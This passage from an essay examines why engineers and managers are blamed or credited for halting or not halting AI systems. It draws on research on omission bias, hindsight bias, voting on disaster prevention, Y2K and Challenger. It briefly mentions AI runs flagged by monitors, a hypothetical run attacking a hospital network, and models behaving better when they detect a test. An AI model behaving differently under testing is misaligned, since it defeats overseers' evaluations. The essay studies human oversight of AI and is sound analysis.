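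Feldman and Albarracín (2016) varied the social norm instead of the previous result. People expected to regret acting more than not acting when the norm favoured inaction, but this difference shrank or reversed when the norm favoured action.

However, regret is an uncertain guide to blame. In the experiment by Jamison and colleagues, participants put more blame on the person who acted but thought the person who kept quiet would feel more regret. Perhaps they assumed that someone wicked enough to act wouldn't be sorry.

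Earlier work suggested that people's short-term regrets are mostly about things they did and their long-term regrets mostly about things they didn't do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists one mixed replication, in which three studies found a weaker version of the pattern and a fourth did not find it. If the pattern holds for halts, a manager might regret a false halt within days but a miss only years later, when she may no longer have the job.

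### Looking foolish

A false halt can be embarrassing even when it does almost no harm. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had each decided independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time, but someone did so in only three of eight groups. When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, 10% of students reported the smoke.

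Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks this happened because nobody wants to look panicky. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because they all know that everyone else has heard it. He argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so people who are waiting until they can show alarm without embarrassment will wait until it is too late.

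Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that people hide their fear but disputes the claim about alarms. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She also asks what everyone is supposed to learn from an alarm that rarely means a fire. In her account, societies respond to many dangers without an alarm. Evidence builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others then find it easier to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit her account better than Yudkowsky's, since the company acted on particular incidents while the wider argument about AI continued, though he had in mind a much larger response than a pause of a few weeks.

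Grace suggests that an alarm may help by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. An alert from OpenAI's detectors could do this for the engineer on duty.

Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, that people saw others staying calm and concluded the smoke was harmless. That would be a mistake in estimating the danger, whereas fear of embarrassment makes people need a higher estimate before they act. Promising engineers that they won't suffer for a false alarm should help if they are afraid of looking foolish. If they are misreading their colleagues' calm, it would be better to have each of them write down an estimate of the danger before they talk.

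### Officials who warn too often

Political scientists call it blame avoidance when officials care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. The theory starts from the observation that voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. An official who knows this may hand an unpopular decision to someone else, or commit herself to a rule so that the result doesn't look like her choice. A manager at an AI company could do the same by letting software decide when to halt a system or by waiting for a government order.

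Blame avoidance can also make people too cautious. Four days after Hurricane Irene struck in 2011, the American public radio station WYSO carried a report in which the psychologist Peter McGraw said that officials can protect themselves by describing the worst possible case. People may grumble afterwards that the storm was hyped, but they are far angrier if they lose their house after someone tells them it is safe to stay.

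Howard Kunreuther, who studies risk management, said that blame depends on how frightening the danger is. In experiments after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people thought a truck bomb was more likely than another hijacked aeroplane, but they would blame the government more for failing to prevent the hijacking. An official who wants to avoid blame would therefore guard against the hijacking, even if preventing truck bombs would save more lives.

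McGraw, Kunreuther and the psychologist Alexander Todorov proposed giving government risk analysts fixed terms, so that they wouldn't lose their jobs after an unlikely disaster and would have less reason to exaggerate. Fixed terms could also help someone who has to order halts, even if the public became no more forgiving.

### Ratings of a train's detector

Müller's (2025) experiments in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* also found more tolerance for false alarms. Participants saw sequences of trackside images in which red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed all the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100.

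In the second experiment, with 33 participants, sequences with faultless detection scored 95.1 on average. Those in which the AI mistook an object for a person scored 78.8, and those in which it missed a person scored 65.3. But some of the missed people were in the train's path, while the objects that caused false alarms almost never were. When the person or object was outside the path, misses scored lower than false alarms only if the person or object was close to the train (68.5 against 77.8). Further away, the two kinds of error scored about the same.

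Danger explains most of the difference. When the AI missed someone on the track just ahead, the average rating fell to 38.3. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to find people, but they still lowered their ratings because of the possible consequences.

A third experiment combined the errors. Sequences with only misses scored 71.5, and adding a false alarm lowered the score by about 6 points, to 65.1. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone lowered scores by about 16 points. People seem to overlook some needless caution when there is also a worse error.

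The participants rated a detector and had no person to blame, and no false alarm made a train brake or run late. The experiments still count against the idea that people dislike false alarms more than misses regardless of what is at stake.

### Can a warning stand in for a halt?

Like a halt, a hurricane warning has a date and a named issuer, but a needless warning does the official very little harm. Each household decides whether to board up the windows or leave town, so the losses are spread among people who partly chose them. A halt gives the system's users no such choice, and the losses may fall on one company or one group of customers who can add them up.

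The hurricane evidence therefore suggests that people will forgive a public, named act of caution if it causes little inconvenience to those affected. It gives little reason to think they would forgive an unnecessary shutdown that lost them a week's work. A compulsory evacuation would be a closer comparison for that kind of shutdown. Cutting off an AI agent's internet access for an hour is much more like a warning than withdrawing a product is.

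The same fear of blame could produce too many warnings and too few halts. An engineer who writes to her manager that a run looks suspicious has protected herself if the run turns out to be dangerous, and has disrupted nobody's work if it doesn't. The manager can then forward the message. The company might have an excellent record of raising concerns and still let the run continue.

### Blame and the default

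The experiments fit the idea that people blame departures from what they expected more than they blame action itself. In the football story, fielding new players was an act in every version, but after a heavy defeat, leaving the team unchanged was the unexpected choice. People expect officials to warn them about hurricanes, so a missing warning stands out. In drug approval, where patients go without a new medicine until a regulator approves it, people often say that the asymmetry is reversed and that regulators fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one.

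The evidence for this is indirect. The studies that varied what was normal measured regret rather than blame, and the vaccine and tennis experiments did not vary what was normal. Ritov and Baron cite earlier work finding that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite of omission bias. The meta-analysis found some sign that a person's role changes the effect, but it included too few studies to establish this. A direct test would vary whether a company's rules called for a halt and ask people how much they blame the engineer.

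If this account is right, the default matters because it usually shapes what people expect. Customers expect a released product to keep working, so a false halt surprises them, while a missed halt at first looks like normal operation. A rule can change these expectations. OpenAI had promised tighter security before the September incident, and its critics attacked the lapse rather than the pause.

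However, people can expect different things from the same company. A safety team that works under the 30-minute rule may regard a false halt as routine, while a customer who has never heard of the rule sees only that someone switched off a working service. Publishing the rule, as OpenAI did in August 2026, gives outsiders a reason to excuse a quick pause, but also a deadline to cite when they blame the company for a late one.

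## Why a correct halt earns little credit

Suppose an engineer stops an AI run that was about to attack somebody's computers. Because the attack never happens, her colleagues see idle machines and a late experiment, just as they would if the run had been harmless. She deserves credit for the halt, but nobody, including her, knows it was correct. Protecting her from blame for false halts doesn't solve this problem.

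### What people learn from a quiet run

An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. If it is dangerous and they leave it running for a month, there is an 80% chance that it will do something that reveals the danger, whereas a harmless system never will.

Imagine 100 such systems, 10 of them dangerous. If the engineers let them all run, eight reveal the danger and 92 stay quiet. Two of the quiet ones are dangerous, so by Bayes' rule the probability of danger after a quiet month is

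(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02/0.92, or about 2%.

Whoever decided to continue therefore seems to have been right 92% of the time. If the engineers halt all 100 systems instead, nothing happens in any of them, and each one still has a 10% probability of being dangerous. Ten of the halts were correct, but unless someone tests for the danger in another way, nobody can tell which ten, and the person who ordered a correct halt can't show that it was correct.

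The gap widens over a career. A manager who lets five such systems run has about a 66% chance of seeing no incident. If she instead halts all five, which is the right decision under the 1% halt threshold used earlier, she has a 41% chance of having stopped at least one dangerous system, but she can't identify it.

A correct halt earns even less credit if observers treat the absence of harm afterward as though the system had been running all month. They then lower their estimate of the danger from 10% to 2%, although they have learned nothing new about it, and the halt starts to look like a mistake.

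The lack of evidence about what a halted system would have done also protects people who halt too often. If only one system in 10,000 were dangerous, engineers who halted every time would never find out how rare the danger was. Letting a system run produces information, which is a reason to continue when the possible harm is small enough to repair.

### Two paradoxes with similar names

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of thinking a danger was small because precautions kept the harm small. For example, governments restricted the pollutants that caused acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about either problem, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. The same mistake can create new risks. People who live behind a levee may come to think that the land never floods, and build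 more houses on it.

Many people called this the prevention paradox during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used that name in 1981 for something different. He observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a heart attack and 99,000 each have a 1% risk. About 100 heart attacks will occur in the first group and 990 in the second. A change of diet that halves everyone's risk would prevent about 495 heart attacks in the second group, but each person's risk there would fall by only half a percentage point, so they would have little reason to feel grateful.

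Rose's paradox could also apply to a halt, if the halt spared millions of people a tiny risk each. Researchers can measure the benefit of a diet by comparing people who adopted it with people who didn't, but the preparedness paradox is harder to correct because there is often no such comparison to make.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many older programs would have read 2000 as 1900. By most estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to find and repair these programs. When only scattered faults appeared on 1 January 2000, many people decided the warnings had been hype.

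The fault was real. Programs failed when engineers set the clocks forward on test machines, and some errors remained after the repairs. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped accepting payments. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome.

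The best evidence that people overreacted comes from countries and firms that prepared much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent comparatively little, but they had few serious failures. Many small firms that made no preparations also had little trouble. If unrepaired computers had threatened a general collapse, these countries and firms should have suffered visibly more than the rest.

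Defenders of the repairs reply that the late starters used software that others had already paid to fix, and that some of them relied less on old computer systems. This probably explains part of the result. The repairs to bank, payroll and power company systems were probably worth making, but many organisations could probably have waited for minor faults to appear and fixed them then.

The comparison with the late starters is much better evidence than the quiet night, because it shows what happened with less precaution. A similar comparison is occasionally possible with AI. If one developer halts a model and a rival releases a comparable one that does no harm for a year, the halt looks less necessary, although the rival's safeguards may partly explain the lack of harm.

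### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Election results offer a way to measure whether people reward precautions. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes for the president's party with federal spending on natural disasters in about 3,100 American counties. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, counted spending in the three years before each one, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

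Spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect, since its standard error implies that the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party little more than 0.1 points at best.

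The preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. The standard error gives a wide range for the four-year figure, from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, so the next project might prevent less damage per dollar than those already under way. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

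Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won none, although its results were plain to see. Preparedness pays almost entirely for things people share, so voters may give it little credit because they prefer money in their own pockets. Another possible explanation, which Healy and Malhotra list but did not test, is that voters can see a relief cheque but can't see the flood that a levee prevented. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Malhotra conceded in Good Authority, a political science site, that he and Healy had no direct evidence of why voters behave as they do.

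The study is also better evidence about credit than about blame. Preparedness spending came to less than a dollar per person a year, so few voters can have noticed it, and they didn't punish it. Halting a popular AI product is far more noticeable. If voters give no credit for precautions that cost them almost nothing, a company can hardly expect customers to be grateful for a precaution that interrupts their work.

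Interest in prevention can rise sharply after a disaster and then fade. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of the city's residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the fall may come from counting only the top concern instead of the top two, but hardly all of it. A company may find it easiest to halt an AI system in the months after another system has caused obvious harm.

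### Rational voters and too little prevention

Prevention can be underfunded even when voters are neither short-sighted nor confused. In Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), fully rational voters are certain that their politicians spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters. Yet they re-elect those politicians at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

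In the model, politicians know their own motives and voters don't. An official who proposes an expensive flood barrier may want to protect the town or to give the contract to a friend. If dishonest officials gain more from large projects, voters have reason to suspect an official who proposes one. An honest official then keeps spending down to avoid looking dishonest, and voters have no reason to replace her because her successor would do the same.

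An AI company's motives for a halt are also hard to see. A company that cancels a release over safety concerns may be telling the truth, or it may have a disappointing product and want a more flattering excuse. A halt is more convincing when it costs the company a lot, but outsiders often can't tell how much it cost.

*To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models a politician who decides whether to take costly action against a possible disaster. If she does nothing, everyone learns whether the danger was real. If she acts, they learn this only some of the time. For example, people can't tell whether there was a flood if a floodgate holds back all the water, but they can if a little gets through.

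Suppose that voters judge only whether the decision looks right on election day. If the politician does nothing, she loses when the danger is real. If she acts, she loses when the danger is not real and people find out. Call the probability of danger q and the probability that the truth emerges after she acts r. She does better by acting when q > (1 − q) × r, which means when

q > r/(1 + r).

If the truth always emerges, she acts when the danger is more likely than not. If it emerges half the time, she acts when the probability of danger is above one third. If it never emerges, she acts on any chance of danger, because nobody can show that she was wrong.

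The same missing evidence that denies people credit for correct halts also shields them from blame for false ones. Whether it encourages or discourages halting depends on what people assume when they don't know whether the danger was real. Voters in the model give the politician the benefit of the doubt because they know she acts only when she thinks the danger is high enough. The cost of acting also doesn't hurt her unless the danger turns out not to have been real. But an engineer who halts a training run has to explain a visible expense right away, and her manager may be less generous. The model's result may also not hold if voters dislike action to begin with.

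More sophisticated voters, who also consider whether a decision suggests that the politician is competent, get worse decisions in this model. A competent politician knows how likely the danger is this time, while an incompetent one knows only the average and therefore always makes the same choice. If competent politicians followed their information, the choice that incompetent ones always make would suggest incompetence, and voters would reject anyone who made it. The only stable outcomes are that every politician acts or that none does, whatever the competent ones know. A safety team that worries too much about looking competent could likewise halt every time or never halt.

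### The public says it wants prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

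The researchers checked whether respondents had thought these opinions through. When asked for their thoughts on disaster spending, 30% of respondents brought up prevention before the researchers had mentioned it, about as many as brought up relief. Reading arguments for relief lowered support for prevention only modestly, and reading arguments for prevention lowered support for relief by a similar amount.

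Respondents also said how likely they were to vote for hypothetical governors. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

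Votes on real proposals provide some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 cases between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures put a disaster-prevention measure to voters at a general election. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to voters over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put prevention below the average. Legislatures may also have waited until just after a disaster to ask.

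The two sets of results can both be right, because voters can reward only what they know about. Survey respondents learn exactly what a governor did and what it cost. In a real election, many voters have heard about the relief effort on the news but have never heard of the flood defences. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. They add that officials underestimate how much their voters care about prevention, and so may not bother to publicise it. They also think officials may listen more to disaster victims, who urgently need help, than to a broad public that mildly prefers prevention.

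Results from a federal programme called Project Impact weakly suggest that publicity matters. In the late 1990s the programme gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. A proper test would be to tell randomly chosen voters about their own government's prevention work shortly before an election and see whether their votes changed.

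Publicity would also reduce the suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model if it let voters check where the money went. People in the 2021 survey did not rate the risk of corruption as an especially strong reason to prefer relief, but they were rating reasons in general and had no particular contracts to suspect.

The survey leaves out the hardest part of judging a halt, which is deciding whether it prevented anything. Respondents only had to decide whether they liked a governor who spent money on prevention. People might approve of cautious AI companies in general and still be annoyed by a particular shutdown if nothing went wrong in the following month. An experiment could describe the same halt to everyone, then tell some people that nothing happened afterwards and others that testers later confirmed the danger.

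### Testing a halted model

A halt leaves an AI model intact, so testers can rerun the task that led to the alarm, whereas nobody can rerun a hurricane season without the levees. Even a model that a government has suspended, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, still exists as a file that its developer can load in isolation. Testers can replace outside services with imitations and repeat the task thousands of times from the same starting point. Engineers did much the same before 2000 when they set the clocks on their test machines forward.

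If the model attacks an imitation of somebody's server in a test, the person who halted it has evidence that the danger was real. A clean result is weaker evidence that it was not. If the initial probability of danger is 10% and the test would reveal a real danger half the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. If the test would reveal a real danger only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 8%, and the halt is nearly as hard to judge as before the test.

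Repeating a test helps catch behaviour that is rare but can show up in the test. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of catching it. But if it misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 attempts will miss it, and a million uses after release would still produce about 100 incidents.

More attempts don't help if the test leaves out whatever made the system dangerous. The original system may have had passwords, a long memory of earlier work or other agents to cooperate with. A model may also behave better if it can tell it is being tested. And if the developer halted a training run because of what the model might become, someone would have to continue the training to find out, since a test of the saved version shows only what the model is like now.

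Even a successful test can't show how much harm the halt prevented. Testers may see the model break into an imitation network, but the real one might have had better defences, or its owners might have noticed the intrusion in time. Testing also carries a risk, since the Hugging Face attack began inside a test.

The credibility of a test also depends on who runs it. A company that wants to restart a profitable product has a reason to design an easy test, and the person who halted it has a reason to keep looking until she finds something. An outside tester would be more believable, especially if everyone agreed beforehand on what result would count as dangerous. Unless someone publishes the result, the public has no reason to change its estimate.

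More testing can also discourage halts. In Fishman and Klunover's model, a politician becomes less willing to act when the truth is more likely to come out, because she is less able to hide a mistake. Suppose a company halts 100 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and uses the test that reveals half of the real dangers. Five halts turn out to be correct and 95 look doubtful, even though each of those 95 systems still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, well above a halt threshold of 1%. If managers count the 95 clean results against the staff who ordered the halts, staff will learn to halt less often. A company that tests its halted systems should therefore promise in advance to judge each halt by what was known at the time.

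## How hindsight makes a missed halt look like negligence

A company could make the same promise to engineers who let a system run, but the promise would be hard to keep after a disaster. Investigators start from the harm and work back to the warning somebody ignored. They have little reason to look at the many similar warnings that came to nothing, so that warning stands out far more than it did at the time. This weakens the claim that people escape blame for missed halts.

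The invented monitoring case shows how ordinary such a warning can be. One run gets a suspicion score 0.2 standard deviations above the harmless average, which puts the probability of danger at about 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold for a halt. The engineer rightly lets the run continue, and it then attacks a hospital's network. The investigators find an alert that she read and dismissed, but they may never learn that, out of 1,000 flagged runs, about 410 harmless ones scored at least as high.

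### Thinking it was obvious

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think the ending was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, tested this on more than 350 students in Israel. They read short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a last line that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

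Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more probable if they thought it had happened. Ratings rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled.

If the investigators in the invented case doubled the odds in the same way, 0.9% would become about 1.7%. Letting the run continue was right at 0.9% but would have been wrong at 1.7%, so even a modest bias can make a defensible decision look like a mistake. Fischhoff also found that hindsight raised the odds more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

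Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who knew no outcome rated it at 4.3. An ignored alert could come to seem more important in the same way. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits her with showing how this led people to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing a few signals among much noise.

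Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the average rise was still 9 points. When he asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who hadn't been told the outcome, the rise was just under 9. The students apparently believed that they and others would have seen the outcome coming.

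FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 people repeat the experiment on ignoring the outcome and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, then about 66% of the time someone who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't. The two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, also covered depressive symptoms, and the later one's conclusion was that the original finding does not replicate well.

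### Good decisions that end badly

Hindsight bias makes the harm seem more predictable. Outcome bias leads people to assume that those who cause accidents have been careless, according to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*. It can occur even when everyone agrees on how likely the harm was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, yet those seven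 had rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. On average, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't also rated the decision higher after a success.

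This falls short of a finding of negligence. Even after a failure, the average rating was above zero, so on balance participants thought the decision was correct. They also held the decision-maker slightly less responsible for a failure than for a success, the opposite of what one would expect if they were looking for someone to blame.

A skipped precaution resembles a missed halt more than a failed operation does. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer and her doctor decided against an X-ray. This was the right choice, because even a positive result would not have made cancer likely enough to justify immediate treatment. On a scale from −30 to 30, 41 students rated the decision −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. But 29 other students rated the same decision −10.5 and −11.0. The evidence of outcome bias is therefore weaker for skipped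 precautions than for risky operations.

Outcome bias can also hurt someone who orders a false halt. Baron and Hershey described a man who took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of winning $300. Students rated his choice higher when he learned that he would have won nothing (15.1) than when he learned that he would have won the $300 (9.3). An engineer who halts a system that later proves harmless is in a similar position to the man who missed out on $300.

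Sometimes it is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose half of all engineers are careful and miss 10% of dangers, while the other half are careless and miss 50%. An outsider who knows only that an engineer missed a danger should think there is an 83% chance she is careless. But once the outsider has read the logs and knows everything she knew, the outcome is no further evidence about the quality of her decision. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for having no consistent way to decide when an outcome should count as evidence.

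### The same flood, before and after

American courts often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. They are supposed to use the probability as it appeared before the harm happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this afterward.

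Seventy-six Stanford students watched slides and listened to a recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost about $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. The rule for halting an AI system gives the same threshold, since a needless precaution wastes $100,000 and failing to prevent a flood costs $900,000 more than preventing it.

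One group acted as a planning committee and decided in advance whether to hire the operator. The other two groups acted as jurors. They learned that the city had not hired the operator, that a flood had damaged a bakery and that the bakery's owner was suing. The witnesses gave essentially the same evidence to every group. In one of the two jury groups, the judge also warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events might have turned out.

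| Group | Students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| Jurors, after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Jurors, with the warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

More than half of the jurors found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the committee members would have made. The judge's warning made no detectable difference. Because there were so few students, the true gap between committee members and jurors could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

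The flood may not explain the whole gap. A trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does, and no group judged the city in court after a winter without a flood. Jurors who held the city liable put the yearly probability of a flood at about 18%, close to the 16% given by committee members who would have hired the operator. Some jurors may have decided on liability first, then picked a probability to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the students decided alone and received no instructions on the burden of proof.

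Other researchers have reduced hindsight bias by making people write down reasons why things could have gone differently, which is more demanding than asking them to imagine a different outcome. Hiding the outcome should work better still, but it is hard to do in a trial, since jurors can guess that something went wrong. An AI company could do it quite easily by mixing the log of the disastrous run, cut off at the moment of decision, with the logs of harmless runs that had similar scores, and asking reviewers which ones they would have halted. If most reviewers let the disastrous run continue, the engineer has a good defence.

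### How much blame a miss threatens

An engineer who expects people to judge her in hindsight should halt earlier. Suppose a flagged run has a 2% chance of being dangerous, so by the 1% threshold she ought to stop it. As before, a false halt costs her 9 on average. Halting therefore has an expected cost to her of 0.98 × 9, or about 8.8. If she lets the run continue, her expected blame is

probability of disaster × her share of the blame × penalty.

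Suppose she would face a penalty of 1,000 if found negligent. If 24% of critics would find her negligent, as in the committee's view of the flood, the average penalty is 240. If 57% would, as among the jurors, it is 570. These percentages come from a story about a bridge, so they are only illustrative. If every missed danger ends in disaster and she takes all the blame, her expected penalty for continuing is 4.8 in the first case and 11.4 in the second. Only the second exceeds the 8.8 penalty for halting, so expecting to be judged in hindsight leads her to halt instead of continue.

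Most engineers would face much less risk than this. Perhaps only one missed danger in ten does visible harm. Half of those harms might happen after the engineer has moved to another job and can no longer be penalized. Four colleagues might also have seen the alert and share the blame equally with her. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Probability of a disaster she answers for | Her share of the blame | Average penalty | Expected blame |
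|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics ignore the outcome | 2% | All | 240 | 4.8 |
| Critics judge in hindsight | 2% | All | 570 | 11.4 |
| Only one missed danger in ten does visible harm | 0.2% | All | 570 | 1.1 |
| Half of the disasters happen after she leaves | 0.1% | All | 570 | 0.57 |
| Four colleagues share the blame | 0.1% | One fifth | 570 | 0.11 |

Hindsight increases her expected blame by a factor of about 2.4, but the other three assumptions together reduce it by a factor of 100. In the last row, the average penalty would have to rise to about 44,000 before she had a selfish reason to halt. Protecting her from blame for false halts seems far more practical, though it would have to cut her average loss from 1 to about 0.1.

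A company that let 1,000 such runs continue in a year could expect two disasters, and the chance of at least one would be about 86%. Outsiders may blame the company even if the employee who saw the alert has left, or if they don't know who it was. The company therefore has much more reason than any of its engineers to want early halts. Its managers may still care more about this year's launch, especially if they expect to leave before anything goes wrong.

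Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that hindsight would push people who might face a lawsuit into taking too many precautions. This makes sense for a city preparing for floods, but it is less convincing for an engineer on a night shift, who may have left the job by the time harm occurs and may share the blame with colleagues. She may also fail to anticipate how harshly people will judge her. Fischhoff's students didn't notice how much knowing the outcome had influenced their judgments, so she may not expect it to influence her critics.

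### Taking the blame or passing it on

After a disaster, leaders can change how people divide the blame. In survey experiments with invented and real crises, Miller and Reeves (2021, *Pass the buck or the buck stops here*) found that elected leaders who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed someone else. This seems to be because people saw the leaders who accepted responsibility as better leaders. Avoiding the crisis was still better for a leader than accepting blame for it.

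A chief executive might therefore protect her reputation by accepting responsibility for a missed halt instead of blaming the engineer on duty. But she answers to a board and to investors, who may care less about character than voters do. Her lawyers may also advise against admitting fault, because an admission that helps with the public can hurt the company in court. If she does accept the blame, the engineer bears less of it and has less reason to halt next time.

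People may also be harsher on someone who took a risk on another person's behalf. In the bypass experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, some participants read that the patient had made the decision himself. Participants rated the patient's and the doctor's decisions about equally after a success, but after a failure they rated the patient's 0.90 and the doctor's 0.45. Someone who lets an AI system run often takes a risk with strangers who never agreed to it, so people may judge her even more harshly than the doctor.

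### From a questionnaire to a punishment

Participants in these experiments knew who had made the decision and what the danger had been. In the flood story, they also knew that an operator would have prevented the damage. People harmed by a real AI system may have to establish all this themselves, and many will give up or never try. Kamin and Rachlinski note that most lawsuits settle before trial, so the result often depends on what lawyers and their clients expect a court to do.

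Questionnaire respondents also don't have to carry out the punishment. A manager who dismisses an engineer for a missed halt has to replace her, and may have to explain why nobody else stopped the run. For these reasons, the experiments probably exaggerate how often individuals are punished for a miss. But they could understate how severe the punishment is, because a story about a flooded bakery arouses much less anger than a disaster that kills people.

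None of these experiments compared the blame for a missed halt with the blame for a false-alarm halt. Kamin and Rachlinski, for instance, did not ask anyone to judge a city that paid for an operator all winter and had no flood. To make the comparison, researchers could describe the same alert to four groups, varying only whether the engineer halts the run and whether the danger is real, and ask each group how much she is to blame and whether she should lose her job. This would measure only what people say they would do to her. Records of real inquiries and prosecutions are better evidence of what happens to people who halt too late.

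## Whom inquiries blame when a halt came too late

Somebody can usually postpone a rocket launch, shut off an oil pipeline or move people away from a volcano. When nobody does and people die, an inquiry or a court often has to decide who should have acted.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had discussed the forecast with NASA by telephone. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published long extracts from testimony about that evening.

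Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the advice, but added that he would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Its managers instead took a half-hour break, during which one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat". They then recommended launching.

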